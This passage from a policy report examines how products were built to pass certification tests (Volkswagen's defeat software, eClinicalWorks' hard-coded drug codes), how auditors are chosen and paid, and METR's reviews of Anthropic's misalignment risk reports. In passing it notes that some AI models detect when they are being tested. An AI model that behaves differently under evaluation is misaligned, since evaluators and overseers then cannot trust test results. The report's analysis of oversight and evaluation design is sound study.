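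Arbel's examples of successful prestige rewards depend on checking. The Baldrige Award, a US prize for well-run organisations, sends examiners to visit its finalists. Arbel cites an analysis that put its benefits at about 820 times its costs, mostly because companies improved their processes while competing for it. His other example is a federal programme that gives safe workplaces a flag and a listing on a government website. Members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but a good injury record is one of the conditions for joining, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the flag.

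The medal would be much harder to game than the leaderboard. With three winners a year, judges could spend months on each, and they could wait until other researchers had reproduced the work or rival companies had adopted it. A company can't easily fake a safety method that its competitors use. But the medal would reward a particular discovery, so a developer could deserve it and still release a dangerous model the same year. A leaderboard could cover every developer and every new model, but it would have to use tests that are quick to run and repeat, which are also the easiest for developers to practise for.

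## Diesel cars and health-record software built to pass the test

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could tell a laboratory from a road and fully controlled pollution only in the laboratory. The US government accused eClinicalWorks, which makes software for doctors' offices, of programming in only the answers that a certification test required. Both products helped their buyers collect public money. Volkswagen admitted the facts and pleaded guilty, but eClinicalWorks settled and denied wrongdoing, so the government's account of its conduct remains an allegation.

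### How the cars recognised the test

A carmaker needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a model in the United States. To get one, it submits results from a published test, in which the car runs on a dynamometer (a treadmill for cars) through a set sequence of speeds. It must also describe any feature that changes how the emissions controls work.

Much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, took full effect with 2007 models. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel that met the limits and attracted enough American customers. Engineers working under them wrote software that recognised the test's published speed sequence. During a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limits. On the road, it switched to another mode and sometimes emitted about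 35 times the permitted amount.

The larger engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution. Cheating let the manufacturer avoid the bigger tank, smaller boot and more frequent servicing that using enough of it on the road would have meant.

In 2012, exhaust parts began to fail in some of the smaller-engined cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, a mode the parts could not withstand for long. They changed the software so that every car started in road mode, and added a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, which doesn't happen during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told customers it was an improvement.

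Some engineers had objected from the start. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. An employee first told a regulator almost nine years later.

### The tax credit for buyers

Buyers of some of these cars received a federal tax credit. The IRS's *Vehicles Certified as Qualified Advanced Lean-Burn Technology Vehicles* (2008) lists a $1,300 credit for the 2009 Jetta diesel, based on Volkswagen's own certification. The size of the credit depended on fuel economy, but a car also had to meet emissions standards to qualify. A Jetta could therefore have had an accurate fuel economy figure and still not have met the requirements for the credit.

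Volkswagen sold at least 60,000 qualifying cars by July 2010, according to a letter from Senators Orrin Hatch and Ron Wyden quoted in Roll Call. The senators thought that more than $50 million in credits might have been paid under false pretences. Accounting Today's *Senator Asks Treasury Not to Revoke Tax Breaks for VW Buyers* reported that Wyden, in another letter, asked the Treasury to recover the money without pursuing buyers who had claimed it in good faith. Arbel's proposed credit for buyers of certified AI would raise the same problem, so the law should make the developer repay the credit if it obtained the certificate by deception.

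### How outsiders found the gap

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. The researchers drove three cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit.

The study, which Volkswagen staff learned of in March 2014, showed the gap but not its cause. For more than a year, the company gave California's air regulator false explanations, such as driving patterns, and offered repairs that did not address the real cause. The regulator ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Federal and state officials then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the California regulator that the cars controlled emissions differently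 on a dynamometer. Volkswagen admitted the cheating two weeks later.

Measurements by outside researchers started the investigation. The researchers could not make Volkswagen explain the results, but regulators could, because the company needed their approval to sell its next models.

Regulators could not rely on the manufacturer's assurances. In March 2015, staff from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, assured California that its larger diesels did not have the same problem, and the state approved them the next day. That September, the EPA told manufacturers it was adding tests to detect cheating software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. By early November, the agency had found such software in the larger diesels too.

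Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, civil penalties of $1.5 billion, and about $11 billion to compensate owners and offset the pollution. That comes to roughly $26,000 for each of the 585,000 cars. If cheating was worth $2,000 per car, for example, a one-in-13 chance of paying $26,000 per car would have made it unprofitable.

The company had $33 billion in cash, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017), so bankruptcy did not limit how much it could be made to pay. Its supervisors may have expected a much smaller penalty, or thought the company was very unlikely to be caught. They also would not have had to pay the company's fines themselves. By April 2014, when staff briefed one of them on the potential fines, the prospect of a large penalty had become a reason to keep hiding the software.

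### Who gained from gaming Europe's fuel tests

European carmakers also exploited a fuel-economy test, often without breaking its rules. They paid the facilities that ran the test, and nothing expressly prohibited them from submitting modified cars. They removed side mirrors, taped over seams and overinflated tyres.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel-consumption figures with fuel purchases by about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. The oldest models used around 12% more fuel on the road than in the test, and models released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since European governments began regulating carbon emissions from cars was false.

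Most of these people drove company cars and may have driven differently from other motorists, but that would not explain why the gap grew. ICCT (2017) found a similar trend in data on about 1.1 million vehicles from several countries, with the gap rising from 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2016.

The same laboratory test had supplied the figures on consumer labels for about a decade, and the gap between its results and actual fuel use had been fairly stable. The gap began to widen sharply after 2007, when the European Union announced binding limits and governments started to tie car taxes to the results, so that the test determined how much companies and their customers had to pay.

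Reynaert and Sallee then simulated a rule that requires each carmaker to cut its average fuel consumption by 5%. If carmakers comply honestly, they must charge more for cars that use a lot of fuel. If they all fake the 5% cut, buyers are about €215 per household better off than under honest compliance, even if they believe the false figures. They save €232 through lower prices and lose €17 by choosing the wrong car. But the public gets more pollution, because average fuel consumption ends up about 1% higher than with no rule, and people buy more cars than under honest compliance.

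The buyers' gain depends on honest compliance being expensive. When the economists assumed that carmakers could add fuel-saving technology cheaply, gaming left buyers €375 worse off, mainly because they missed out on cars that would have saved them money.

Customers may therefore have little reason to complain about a false certificate if the harm falls on other people. Competitors may not complain either. In the simulations, a carmaker that games the rule alone raises its profit by 38%, and one that stays honest while all the others cheat loses 16%. The Energy Star programme relied partly on rivals to report false claims, but rivals are unlikely to report a practice they have all adopted.

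### Sixteen drug codes

In 2009, Congress created a programme to pay doctors and hospitals for adopting electronic health records. A doctor could receive up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Doctors had to use certified software and confirm each year that they had met goals such as sending prescriptions electronically.

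The money did lead hospitals to adopt electronic records. KFF Health News' *Death By 1,000 Clicks* reported in 2019 that the share of hospitals with them had risen from 9% in 2008 to 96%, and that the government had spent $36 billion. The quality of the software depended largely on the certification.

To earn the certificate, a software company had to declare that its product met the requirements and then pass a laboratory test. The laboratory followed a script that the company could read beforehand. One requirement was that prescriptions use RxNorm, a standard set of codes that identify each drug, form and dose, so that a pharmacy's computer can interpret them.

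The test script covered 16 drugs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, eClinicalWorks typed the codes for those 16 drugs into its software instead of enabling it to look up any code in the full database. The software passed in July 2013, and passed again in May 2015 when the certifier rechecked it with the same 16 codes. According to the complaint, the company told officials about the missing codes only in December 2016, after learning of the government's investigation.

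The government alleged other faults that could endanger patients. The software did not reliably record orders for scans, for example, and warnings about dangerous drug combinations could stop working when a doctor customised a prescription. In 2016, the company warned customers that one fault could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength.

KFF Health News describes the case of Annette Monachelli, whose doctor used eClinicalWorks to order a head scan in 2012. According to government court filings, the software never sent the order. She died of a brain aneurysm about two months after first seeing her doctor about her pain. Her husband sued the clinic, and a government lawyer assigned to defend it began to investigate the software. The government's settlement with eClinicalWorks did not establish that the software contributed to her death.

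New York City hired Brendan Delaney in 2010 to help introduce the software at the Rikers Island jail complex, where he found unreliable medication lists and counted 1,884 laboratory tests with no recorded outcome. He sued under the False Claims Act in May 2015, and the government later took over the case.

In May 2017, eClinicalWorks and some of its staff agreed to pay $155 million, of which Delaney received about $30 million. The company also had to hire an outside organisation to assess its quality controls for five years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims* notes that there was no determination of liability. In a statement quoted by VTDigger (2017), the company maintained that it had tested its software before release and had dealt with certification problems through the government's process.

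By November 2016, 39,480 healthcare providers using the software had applied for incentive payments. The settlement comes to about $3,900 per provider, less than a tenth of the maximum Medicare would pay one doctor. The government's actual loss is unclear, because many providers would have received less than the maximum and some could have qualified with other software.

### Later cases and field testing

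The government made similar accusations against other software companies. Law360's *United States of America v. Greenway Health, LLC* records Greenway's $57.2 million settlement in 2019. Whistleblowers started the cases against Modernizing Medicine (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, 2022) and NextGen Healthcare. All three companies settled, so these too are allegations.

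| Company | Settlement | Some of the allegations | Who started the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenway Health | $57.2 million, 2019 | Altered the software it submitted for testing | The government |
| Modernizing Medicine | $45 million, 2022 | Sold software that fell short of certification standards, and paid kickbacks | A former executive |
| NextGen Healthcare | $31 million, 2023 | Passed with an extra product built only to run the test scripts | Two health workers at a customer |

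The second check on eClinicalWorks suggests that retesting software after its release helps only if the new test differs from the old one. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, had required certifiers to inspect a random sample of products in use, but it stopped enforcing this in September 2017, four months after the eClinicalWorks settlement.

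A 2016 law also required companies to test their certified software in real use. Companies wrote the test plans and reported the results themselves, so a report of no problems was weak evidence that the software worked.

ONC has since moved to reduce this testing. Its December 2025 proposal would abolish the plans and limit the reported results mainly to how software exchanges data, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*. In its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview Presentation* (2026), ONC estimates that the proposed cuts to the certification programme would save each company an average of 4,000 hours in the first year, or $400,000 at $100 an hour. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* (2026) removes some requirements and revises others.

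In 2016, the Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organisation, independently tested how hospitals' systems responded to simulated drug orders. The systems failed to flag 39% of the potentially harmful orders, according to KFF Health News. Software needed the ordering function to be certified, but hospitals often configured it differently, so a laboratory test of the original product could not have shown how well each hospital's version worked.

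### Tests that are harder to game

The simplest improvement is to choose test questions at random. If a product handles a share s of all possible cases, its chance of passing k random ones is sᵏ. Software that handles only a tenth of drug codes has a 1% chance of passing two random checks. Software with only 16 codes out of many thousands would almost certainly fail the first. Rarer faults require more testing. A tester needs 59 random cases to have a 95% chance of catching a product that fails in one case out of 20.

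Random questions do not help if the product can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's steering-wheel check could help the software identify a dynamometer whatever speeds the tester chose, and some AI models now detect tests without being programmed to. Test conditions therefore need to vary too. ICCT (2017) compared fuel-economy figures internationally and found that those on American car labels, which come from five driving cycles instead of two, were the most realistic.

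Honest companies use published test scripts to find out what a standard requires, and secret tests remove that guidance. A company that fails a secret test may also find it hard to challenge the result. A certifier can reduce both problems by publishing the requirements and some practice questions, keeping the real questions secret until the test, and releasing them afterwards. The certifier must then pay for new questions for each test.

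Checks after release can find faults that no laboratory test covers, but by then customers have the product and the company may have its reward. In medicine, these checks also take up hospital staff's time and require protection for patients' data. A programme could hold back part of the reward until after an independent field check, though honest companies would then wait longer for their money.

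Whistleblowers cost the government little up front, but investigations are slow and some accusations are wrong. Protection should cover customers' employees as well as the company's own, since Delaney worked for a customer. Software companies often used contracts to discourage customers from discussing safety problems, and Congress had to ban these gag clauses. The False Claims Act excludes tax claims, so a whistleblower reporting a developer's fake claim for an AI safety tax credit would have to rely on the IRS's separate reward programme.

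Outside researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission, because anyone can borrow a car and drive it. Health-record software is much harder to study independently, since researchers need access to a working hospital system and may need the software company's consent to publish what they find. A certifier could require companies to allow such research. Companies would have to spend time supporting the researchers and might need to protect trade secrets, but they could not block the publication of unfavourable results.

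## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The carmakers that exploited Europe's fuel-economy test paid the facilities that ran it. A facility that refused to test a car with taped seams would have risked losing the carmaker's business to a facility that agreed. The same conflict of interest arises whenever a company picks and pays its own auditor, as it would under most proposals for AI audits.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one client and expects to keep that client for five years. An honest but damaging report could cost the auditor that $1 million, plus the business of other companies that hear it is strict. If outsiders expose only one in 20 lenient reports, exposure must cost the auditor about $20 million for honesty to be more profitable.

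### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The court ordered highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory.

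Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

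- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
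- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, and that 73% only just met it. The colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%.

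Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore isn't explained by better auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference also came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell by almost half, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

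The worst polluters made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the plant was over the limit by less than half. An accurate report therefore gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if its pollution was extreme.

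Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the new system's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. The cost figure includes the plants' new pollution equipment but not the expense of running it, and the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Some would probably have failed alone. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and continued to invent readings. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and only in the new system. This suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Two years was also too short to learn whether auditors and colleges would eventually collude.

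### What Gujarat kept

The board approved the changes in 2012 but needed the court's permission, so they took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee.

The repeat measurements did not continue. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that officials were still only reading the audit reports that year. A former official said the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie thinks the obstacle may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

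Without repeat measurements, the board can hardly tell an honest auditor from a dishonest one. Nobody seems to have measured whether the gains in accuracy lasted, but CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, gives some reason to doubt that they did. It examined audit reports on 26 plants and found air pollution data that did not match the board's own inspections. However, it does not give the size or frequency of the mismatches, and its sample included refineries and power stations, which are much bigger than the plants in the experiment.

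CAG also found that the number of industries the board supervised more than tripled between 2008 and 2020, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter. Regulators this short of staff need private auditors the most but are also the least able to check their work.

In August 2025, India adopted random assignment of auditors nationally. However, the rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. In Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, the pollution specialist Nivit Kumar Yadav warns that audits could become a formality unless companies must disclose the results. Disclosure would also let outsiders compare an auditor's figures with other evidence, which would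 partly make up for the lack of repeat measurements.

### The PIP breast implants

Europe took a different approach after a scandal over medical devices. European governments leave the certification of riskier devices to notified bodies, most of which are private organisations. The manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays it.

The French company PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to certify its breast implants. In 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures, French government inspectors visited the factory. They found that PIP had filled most of its implants since 2001 with a cheaper silicone gel not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

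TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits. The certifier never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. A patient who later sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the switch.

In that patient's case, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The ruling gave certifiers little reason to look for such evidence. The German courts rejected the patient's claim, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

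European rules that took full effect in 2021 require certifiers to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test samples. Governments also vet the certifiers more strictly than before. A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same approval and must disclose any earlier refusal, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient certifier. However, the manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier.

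Stricter vetting left too few certifiers for the work. By October 2022, certifiers had received about 8,000 applications under the new rules and issued about 2,000 certificates. Approval often took more than a year, and manufacturers complained of higher costs. In 2023, the European Union postponed its deadlines for existing devices to as late as the end of 2028. A country that introduced demanding licences for AI evaluators would start with far fewer evaluators than Europe had device certifiers.

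### Who would choose and pay AI evaluators

American laws and proposals for AI audits mostly follow the European pattern of regulating the auditor and letting the company choose.

| Law or proposal | Who chooses | Who pays | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | Developer | Developer | State designation, and no pay tied to results |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developer | Developer | Accepted auditing standards, and disclosure of conflicts of interest |
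| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Developer | Developer | Federal licence |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Developer, or random assignment in some cases | Possibly government or a common industry fund | Certified independence, and possibly ratings and a licence |

Even if evaluators must be licensed, a developer can pick the most lenient one. Frequent audits can worsen the evaluator's conflict of interest by making each client more valuable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported in September 2026 that a Massachusetts proposal would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic supported the proposal, while OpenAI and Google opposed it.

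The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June comes closest to the Gujarat design. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests public or pooled funding, and a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take a job with a developer. The framework would require developers to engage an evaluator and evaluators to certify their independence, but random assignment and pooled funding are optional. A legislature could therefore adopt the requirements and still let developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

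Anthropic's later bill seems to have moved in that direction. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft the company had circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence. This would let small, experienced groups start work immediately, without a bottleneck like the one Europe created. But the government would have no easy way to remove an evaluator that wrote misleading reports.

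Pooled funding would be affordable. The proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists put the cost of testing a handful of developers' models at up to $50 million a year after the first year. Split among five developers, that is at most $10 million each, or 1% of the $1 billion in annual AI research spending that would bring a developer under Anthropic's framework. The levy would have to be compulsory, because a developer that can withdraw its contribution after a bad report still has influence over the evaluator.

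Some evaluators avoid the payment problem voluntarily. METR, a donor-funded non-profit that tests frontier models, does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. But refusing payment does not give an evaluator a right to inspect anything. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, including METR, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A developer that dislikes their conclusions can offer less access next time. An unpaid evaluator therefore needs a legal right of access as much as a paid one does.

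A government evaluator would need neither the developer's money nor its goodwill. Anthropic's framework says one could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. The Washington Examiner piece argues for licensed private verifiers because adequate tests do not exist yet and someone has to invent them quickly. Government evaluators may also have conflicts of interest. The Department of War, for instance, could hardly have evaluated Anthropic impartially during their dispute. Assigning evaluators at random gives developers some protection, since officials cannot then send the harshest evaluator to a company they dislike.

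### Few evaluators and many secrets

Assigning evaluators to developers is useful even when qualified evaluators are scarce. If only two are qualified, a developer will get one of them whoever chooses, but assignment still prevents the developer from replacing that evaluator after a bad report. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, probably because it paid better. A generous fixed fee could similarly attract new AI evaluators, but training them would take time.

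Random assignment has a drawback when evaluators differ in skill. A developer that wants to find its model's flaws may know which team is best at finding them, and a random draw could assign a weaker one. Anthropic's suggestion of assigning only highly rated evaluators would help if the ratings reflect skill. The framework's example of a rating criterion is the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning, which is easier to judge than whether the evaluator missed something.

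Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Several industry groups want auditors to have a professional duty to protect trade secrets, according to a letter quoted by the California Assembly committee. A developer that can't choose its evaluator can't avoid one that also works for a rival. Changing evaluators also spreads the secrets more widely. If a regulator picked one of four evaluators at random every year, an average of about three would have evaluated a given developer after five years.

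Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A three-year term would suit AI developers for the same reason, and would expose their secrets to fewer people. The evaluator might grow too friendly with the staff, but it would have no renewal to lose by criticising them. A developer could also be allowed to reject an evaluator with a proven conflict of interest, provided the regulator then drew the replacement. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to keep confidential details secret but otherwise leave them generally free to publish their concerns. Without that freedom, a developer could use confidentiality to suppress a bad report.

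### When a second measurement is expensive

Collecting and analysing a plant's samples in Gujarat cost about $400, so repeating a fifth of the measurements was cheap. Evaluating a frontier model might cost $5 million, in which case repeating one evaluation in five would add an average of $1 million to each. The second team would probably be one of the few other qualified evaluators, and it might go easy on the first team because their roles could be reversed the next year. The colleges that repeated the measurements in Gujarat did not have this conflict of interest. A government team could do the repeat evaluations for AI if it did no first evaluations itself.

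That team could rerun some tests from every evaluation rather than every test from a few. Suppose an evaluator invented 10% of its test results. Rerunning 20 results chosen at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one invented result. A developer can store the exact model that the evaluator tested, so the second team can test the same one. This is an advantage over the checks in Gujarat, where a plant's pollution could change in the ten days between visits. Some results would still vary by chance, so the team would have to allow for small differences.

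Rerunning tests can expose invented results, but it can't show whether the evaluator chose easy tests or made little effort to break a model's safeguards. To discourage such weak testing, the second team could spend a few days looking for dangerous behaviour that the first had missed. If it found any, that would be strong evidence of a poor evaluation, but a few days is too short for a clean result to prove much.

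Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat design to transfer to AI. It requires a trustworthy second reading, and none exists for a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is low". If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have a reason to give the conventional answer, and an evaluator with an unusual but correct concern would lose money by raising it. Evaluators could still earn a bonus for test results that the second team reproduces and receive a flat fee for their overall judgement.

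Even when an evaluation is accurate, a bad result needs to have consequences. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the board was likely to punish them. If an AI developer keeps its tax credit or government contract after a bad report, it has much less reason to fix what the evaluator found.

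## What an auditor can check at a frontier AI developer today

An evaluator can judge only the evidence it sees, even when a regulator assigns it and a levy funds it. Frontier AI developers create and store most of that evidence themselves. The table compares seven kinds of evidence and the rewards each could reasonably support.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How to fake it | Cost of checking | What it shows about safety | Rewards it could support |
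|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and staff records | Developer, with copies at banks and suppliers | Relabel ordinary research | Low | How much effort went in, not whether it worked | Tax credit |
| Computing logs | Developer and its cloud provider | Mislabel what a job was for | Low for totals, high for purposes | How much computing power safety work received | Tax credit |
| Written procedures and proof of their use | Developer | Write the records afterwards, or go through the motions | Moderate | Whether staff did what the company promised | Purchasing preference |
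| Test results | Whoever ran the tests | Train for the test, or pick an easy one | High | How a model behaves when tested | Purchasing preference or certification premium, for everyday errors |
| Incident records | Developer, outside testers and victims | Avoid looking | High | Some real failures | Liability safe harbor, as a duty to report |
| Monitoring data | Developer | Leave some activity out | High | What the monitor managed to notice | Purchasing preference or liability safe harbor, alongside other evidence |
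| Machine-checked proofs | Anyone, if the code is public | Prove less than the company advertises | Very low to rerun, higher to interpret | That a piece of software has one stated property | All four, but only for that property |

An auditor can easily confirm that a company spent money or held a meeting. Evidence about how a model will behave takes more work to check and is often less conclusive. In 2026, METR, a donor-funded evaluator, tried to assess such evidence at Anthropic.

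### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The longest argument in Anthropic's report is about misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

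Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also thinks they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If a model misbehaved anyway, Anthropic rates its safeguards as likely to prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the hidden, pervasive kind.

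Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material omitted from the public version, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Such a review is inexpensive. If three people each spent two weeks on it at an illustrative $200 an hour, it would cost $48,000.

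Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A reward for safety work would need a finding that the developer's safeguards themselves reduce the risk, separate from any finding that the risk is low. Suppose a government gave a liability safe harbor to every developer whose catastrophic risk an outside reviewer judged to be low. Anthropic would have qualified in October, but mostly because its models could not yet do enough damage. A developer with similar models and worse safeguards might have qualified too. A few months later, the same reviewer could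 reach a different verdict about a more capable model, even if the developer's safety work had improved.

Withheld examples in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied only on the public report, such as a government agency awarding a contract, would have formed too favourable a view.

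Anthropic wrote even the internal version to argue for a conclusion. A careful reader can find gaps in such an argument but can't find facts that the company withheld or hadn't noticed.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company's comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. A veto is still a poor arrangement for a programme that pays rewards. If a developer commissioned four reviews and blocked the two critical ones, the public would see two favourable reviews and might never learn of the others.

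### What deeper access changed

Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a review of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

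Checks before a model's release have been quicker. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning, to assess how well it could do AI research. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

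Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like" access and that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. According to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

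If each evaluator cost $400,000, a team of six would cost $2.4 million a year. That is about a quarter of 1% of a $1 billion annual research budget, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, and developers will probably worry more about exposing their secrets.

The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

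METR saw little in the October review, which Anthropic did not redact. It saw a great deal in November, but the public received few of the reasons for its conclusions. An agency that based a reward on an assessment like November's would have to take METR's word for much of it, like the FDA reviewers who received only a statement that a software company had passed its appraisal. One remedy is to give the agency the unredacted assessment in confidence. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would license private evaluators, would direct officials to create a secure way to submit such reports.

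The November work also shows what outsiders miss without access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

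No one can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. But if a reward or a legal duty depended on whether the figure was above or below 2, that difference could be worth millions of dollars, and the developer would choose the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

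Outside review can also get a company to correct its claims. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. A reward could encourage such corrections by letting a developer fix a flawed safety argument before the final decision. GAO wanted carbon capture companies to have a similar chance.

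### Money, staff and computing power

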